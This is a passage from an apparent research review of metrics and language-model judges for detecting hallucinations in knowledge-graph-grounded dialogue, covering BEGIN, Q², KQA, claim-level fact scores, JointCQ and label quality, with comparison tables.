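SummaC's method looks well suited to graphs because each triplet can become one source sentence, but a reply sentence often combines facts. For example, "Yes Frank Beddor wrote it, who also wrote Seeing Redd" needs two triplets, and neither alone entails the whole sentence. Splitting the reply into claims first would solve this.

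### Word overlap and long sources

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) describes a later and much larger version of BEGIN, with 12,288 replies from four dialogue systems, each trained on three sets of conversations. Three annotators classified each reply as fully supported by its source, not fully supported, or generic.

In one example, a system replied that *Pokémon* "was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin". Both names come from the source, which lists them as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*. To test the metrics on such replies, the researchers grouped replies by how much text they copied from the source. On all seven scoring metrics, including Q², unsupported replies with a lot of copied text scored higher on average than supported replies in the system's own words, which shows that the metrics were partly measuring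 word overlap.

Q² was the only metric that still clearly separated supported replies from unsupported ones when the replies copied little. But it couldn't tell generic replies from unsupported ones, so a system that admits it doesn't know something scores about as badly as one that makes something up.

Word overlap is at least as misleading when the source is a graph. If the subgraph contains both *The Looking Glass Wars* and Terry Pratchett, every word of the false reply "Terry Pratchett wrote The Looking Glass Wars" can appear in the source.

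Replies to long sources got the lowest scores. The average source was 27 words long in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 215 in the film conversations of CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. In the last two, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. The three sets also differ in topic and style, so length may not be the only cause. Turning a subgraph into text could create the same problem, since thirty triplets written as eight-word sentences already come to 240 words. KQA avoids it by comparing one answer with a short list of candidates.

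Larger models may help with long sources. In *TRUE*, scores fell for sources of more than 200 tokens, but Q² and the ANLI model stayed above 82.5 even for sources of more than 500 tokens.

The BEGIN study also reports poor results for entailment classifiers, but these results need careful interpretation. The best classifier had an F1 of 45.9, and one trained on a standard entailment dataset reached only 36.4. To get three classes, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues treated "neutral" as generic. An invented fact that doesn't contradict the source is also neutral, so a classifier that labeled it correctly would still be marked wrong. The same models might do much better if they were tested only on whether the source entails the reply.

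### Checking each claim

If a reply is split into claims and passes only when every claim passes, each additional claim gives the checker another chance to reject a faithful reply by mistake. A checker that accepts 90% of true claims would accept only 73% of faithful replies with three claims, assuming its errors are independent.

*Atomic-SNLI* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. With the verdicts combined by simple logical rules, an entailment model recognized 90.6% of entailed statements with one fact, 49.0% of those with two and 20.7% of those with three. The last figure is uncertain because it represents about 6 of 29 statements. Still, independent errors can't explain a fall to 49.0% for two facts. The splitting probably produced some parts that the source didn't clearly entail.

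The dialogue fact score, which Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025) used on OpenDialKG, avoids this by scoring the claims and not the whole reply:

1. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B splits each complete sentence of the reply into single facts, with instructions not to add anything.
2. The system collects names from these facts and the dialogue, and retrieves the Wikipedia articles with those titles.
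3. The model reads the dialogue history and the retrieved passages. It then judges whether each fact is correct, or answers "Not Enough Information" if the fact is an opinion or has no direct support.
4. The score is the share of correct facts.

The results imply that step 4 excludes facts that lack enough information to be judged. One system scores 84.79 although 62.65% of its facts are in that group, which would be impossible if they counted as failures. The score must therefore be S ÷ (S + C), where S is the number of supported facts and C is the number of contradicted ones. This is the same formula as the knowledge precision of Galetzka and colleagues.

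This makes the score easy to misread. The table compares two systems from the paper. The last two columns show the share of supported facts, estimated from the first two figures, and human annotators' ratings of informativeness on a scale from 0 to 2.

| System | Dialogue fact score | Not enough information | Supported, of all facts | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GA-DRG | 87.73 | 59.20% | 36% | 0.60 |
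| Flan-T5-XXL with TG-DRG-R | 77.77 | 20.35% | 62% | 1.65 |

GA-DRG has the highest score in the paper, but only about a third of its facts have support. A system can raise its score by making statements that nobody can check, and extrinsic hallucinations can go unpenalized in the same way. If the Wikipedia articles on Adam Brown and *King Kong* don't mention each other, the model should label the claim that he was in the film as lacking information, so the claim doesn't lower the system's score.

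The model had 78% agreement with human annotators on OpenDialKG, and this held on a second dataset, HybriDialogue. Because the annotators followed the same instructions as the model, the agreement shows that the model applies the three labels much as people do, but not whether it is right to leave one of them out.

The hardest step may be writing claims that make sense on their own. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write each claim and a search query for it in a single pass. For the reply about Beddor, it might pair the claim "The Looking Glass Wars came out in 1951" with the query "The Looking Glass Wars publication year". A second Qwen model then compares the claim with ten Google search results. An error carried over into the query could spoil the search, but the second model would still judge the claim itself.

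Xu and colleagues tested the system on answers to general questions, not on dialogue. They used ANAH, which has 1,000 answers in English and Chinese, and HalluQA, which has 206 in Chinese.

| Method | ANAH, accuracy | HalluQA, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.40% | 76.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.60% | 72.82% |
| FacTool, an earlier method with search | 71.40% | 56.80% |
| JointCQ | 74.20% | 80.58% |

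JointCQ's lead over DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 may come largely from its search results, because those two models ran without search. On HalluQA, its lead over DeepSeek R1 is also within the margin of error. A fairer test of JointCQ's queries is to search with the claims instead, which lowered F1 on ANAH by 4.82 points.

The second Qwen model agreed with human labels on 91.4% of 93 claims, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is in the earlier steps. When they built their training data, only 61.8% of the claims made sense without context on the first attempt, while more than 90% met each of the other criteria. Dialogue is probably harder, because a reply like "Yes, he did" can't be understood without the preceding conversation.

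### How good are current language-model judges?

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent test. It uses texts written from real graphs of one to seven triplets, though it does not include conversations. The judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, used BinEval, a method from *Ask, Don’t Judge* that replaces one overall rating with separate yes/no questions. Three questions covered unsupported facts, wrong entities and wrong relations. To measure coverage, the judges also answered whether the text expressed each triplet.

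To check the judges, one researcher annotated the texts that two systems, T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra, had written for the same 110 graphs.

| Error | Found by people | Caught by DeepSeek | Caught by GLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or altered name, or wrong relation | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Text that omits a triplet | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Unsupported addition | 12 | 1 in total for both judges | |

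The coverage questions are a modern version of KQA's questions. Each comes from a triplet, and the model looks for the answer in the text, but it can answer no. The language-model judges did this well, though they raised some false alarms.

They were very poor at noticing plausible additions. This matters for dialogue because most hallucinations on OpenDialKG are extrinsic. An invented film title may be easier to notice than the additions in this test, so the miss rate may not apply to dialogue. On the full set of texts, the judges did catch one kind of addition, where a text described a relation more specifically than the graph did, such as "plays for" where the graph had "club".

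These numbers are small. The judges may also look better than they are, because a second researcher who settled the disputed cases could see the judges' explanations. Both judges were fast models with reasoning switched off, and a stronger model that reasons first might find more of the additions.

A language-model judge can agree with people on most texts and still miss the unfaithful ones. *SimXAI* (2026) reports that such a judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether a dialogue system's replies matched the output of its tools. In the counts for Nemotron-3-Ultra, people found 9 unfaithful texts out of 110. The judge, GLM, missed all nine and wrongly flagged two others. It still agreed with people on 99 of the 110 texts (90%), but its Cohen's kappa was −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

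Other recent results are also mixed. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six language models on real conversations. Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, but the study concluded that no model was reliable enough without further training. *CompliBench* (2026) tested whether judges notice when a dialogue system breaks its operator's guidelines. Leading models had only modest accuracy, flagging acceptable turns and missing real violations. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat them after training on the task. Detecting guideline violations differs from detecting factual errors, but the result suggests that a small specialized model, like the one KQA uses, is still a reasonable choice.

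### Questions or a direct verdict?

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the same language model works better when it answers questions about a reply or when it simply judges the reply. The paper compares three methods on four datasets, using two small language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The methods test whether a model's answers are consistent, with no source to check them against.

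ConFactCheck, the paper's own method, writes a question about each name or number in an answer and has the language model answer it from scratch. The paper compares it with two versions of SelfCheckGPT, which generates more answers to the same prompt and compares them with the first. One version makes this comparison using multiple-choice questions, and the other asks a language model whether the new answers support each sentence of the first. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve.

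| Method | Mean of eight settings | WikiBio, LLaMA | WikiBio, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT with questions | 0.706 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a direct prompt | 0.785 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| ConFactCheck (questions) | 0.785 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The direct prompt beat the older question method in every setting and tied with ConFactCheck on average. The tie may overstate ConFactCheck's accuracy, because ConFactCheck uses GPT-4.1-mini to compare answers, and the same model decided which answers were hallucinations in three of the four datasets. On WikiBio, a set of biographies with its own labels, the direct prompt was ahead by at least 0.05.

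Results outside hallucination detection are similar. *SESSE* (2026) broke judgments about which of two replies was better into smaller questions. With capable judges, this method's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of a single reasoned verdict, but it needed about 282 model calls per example. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study by Zhang in which a judge with a detailed rubric beat one that checked small units separately, on tasks where completeness mattered. Separate checks can make it harder to notice that something is missing. None of these studies used conversations based on a graph, so it is still unknown whether their results hold for the replies that KQA scores.

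### When the labels favor the wrong metric

All these comparisons depend on their labels, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) showed how much the labels can affect results. It studied detectors that predict hallucinations from signals such as a model's uncertainty. Earlier work had often tested such detectors with automatic labels, which mark an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

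The researchers relabelled the answers with GPT-4o-mini. One detector was based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions. With the new labels, that detector's ROC AUC on one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. Some other detectors scored higher after the relabelling.

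Answer length is part of the cause. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always fell below the ROUGE cutoff, whether or not they were correct, so a detector could do well just by flagging long answers. With the new labels, the average length of a model's answers still predicted hallucinations about as well as some sophisticated detectors.

Three people labelled 200 answers, including many on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.736 and ROUGE's was 0.401, and both had a recall of 0.957. The precision gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, but it is large enough to make ROUGE labels a poor standard.

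Such labels can be wrong, as the Adam Brown replies show. The invented reply "Yes, he was in the movie King Kong" shares six words in order with the reference, for a ROUGE-L of 0.63, so it would be labeled "correct". SURGE's faithful reply about two other *Hobbit* films scores at most 0.27, so it would be labeled "hallucination". KQA should judge both replies correctly, but a test with these labels would count both verdicts as errors.

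*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are often the most reliable automatic evaluators but tend to overestimate faithfulness. If a metric is tested against labels from a language model that misses additions, it will appear to raise false alarms when it catches them. Researchers who validate a metric therefore need at least some human labels, and they should report how well reply length and word overlap do on the same test.

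### What questions still offer

Question answering produces a record that shows readers why a reply failed. If a system credits *The Looking Glass Wars* to Terry Pratchett, KQA's record contains the question, the answer the model marked ("Pratchett" or "Terry Pratchett"), and the accepted answer, "Frank Beddor". But claim splitting and yes/no questions to a language model give a similar record, and they can cover more of the reply.

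Low compute is a clearer advantage, at least for KQA. KQA runs its model once per question, whereas the dialogue fact score runs a model more than 600 times as large several times per reply. Q² takes more compute than KQA because it needs several model runs for each span. A single entailment check takes less compute than Q² and was about as accurate overall in *TRUE*. String matching takes the least compute and ranks systems almost exactly as KQA does.

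The best argument for KQA is that it can be a fixed test if researchers share the questions and the trained model. Its questions and accepted answers come from the graph and the reference replies, so they are the same for every system, and a saved copy of the model will give the same scores years later. Language-model judges differ in how strict they are. In the study by Priyanka and colleagues, DeepSeek found a faithfulness error in 9.2% of GPT-5 mini's texts, while GLM found one in 3.4% of them. The two judges ranked systems similarly, but their scores weren't interchangeable. A company can also change or withdraw a judge at any time.

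The older metrics are still not accurate enough to judge single replies. Q² did well on the dialogue sets in *TRUE* but was close to chance on the ChatGPT replies in HaluEval. Nobody has measured KQA's error rate directly. The coverage results suggest that a current language model that can decline to answer, as in LLM-KAT, would do well on the facts that KQA's questions cover. The check would still miss an invented remark elsewhere in the reply.
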